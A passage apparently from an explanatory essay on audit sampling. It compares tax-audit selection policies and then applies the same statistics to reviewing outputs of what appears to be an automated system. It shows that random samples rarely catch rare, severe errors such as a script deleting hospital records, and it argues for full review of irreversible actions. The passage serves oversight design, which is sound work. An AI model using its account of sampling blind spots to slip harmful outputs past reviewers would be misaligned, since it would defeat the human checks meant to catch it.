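| Highest predicted amount, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| By chance, with better odds for riskier returns | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The last policy gave every return some chance of selection and then weighted the results. It found 93% as much unpaid tax as the purely targeted policy, and its estimates had almost no bias, so random selection doesn't have to mean finding much less unpaid tax. But any single year's estimate could easily be off by a quarter. Choosing 10% of the returns at random gave steadier estimates but left some bias. An organization that mainly wants to notice large blind spots might prefer the 10% design, while one that must publish an unbiased figure would need the weighted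 one.

Random audits rarely find errors that are both rare and severe, and this objection is harder to answer. If one of the 9,000 outputs would delete a hospital's records, a random sample of 300 has a 3.3% chance of including it. Even a sample of 3,000 would miss it two times in three. Estimates of total loss also become very unstable, because a $1 million error adds $30 million to the estimate if a 1-in-30 sample includes it and nothing if it doesn't.

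Random audits are the wrong way to prevent disasters, so reviewers should fully check any output that could do irreversible damage, whatever its score, and some actions should be impossible without a backup. Random audits can still reveal gaps in the team's rule for recognizing dangerous outputs. If an audit turns up a harmless-looking script that was able to delete files, the rule is incomplete, even if that script did no damage.
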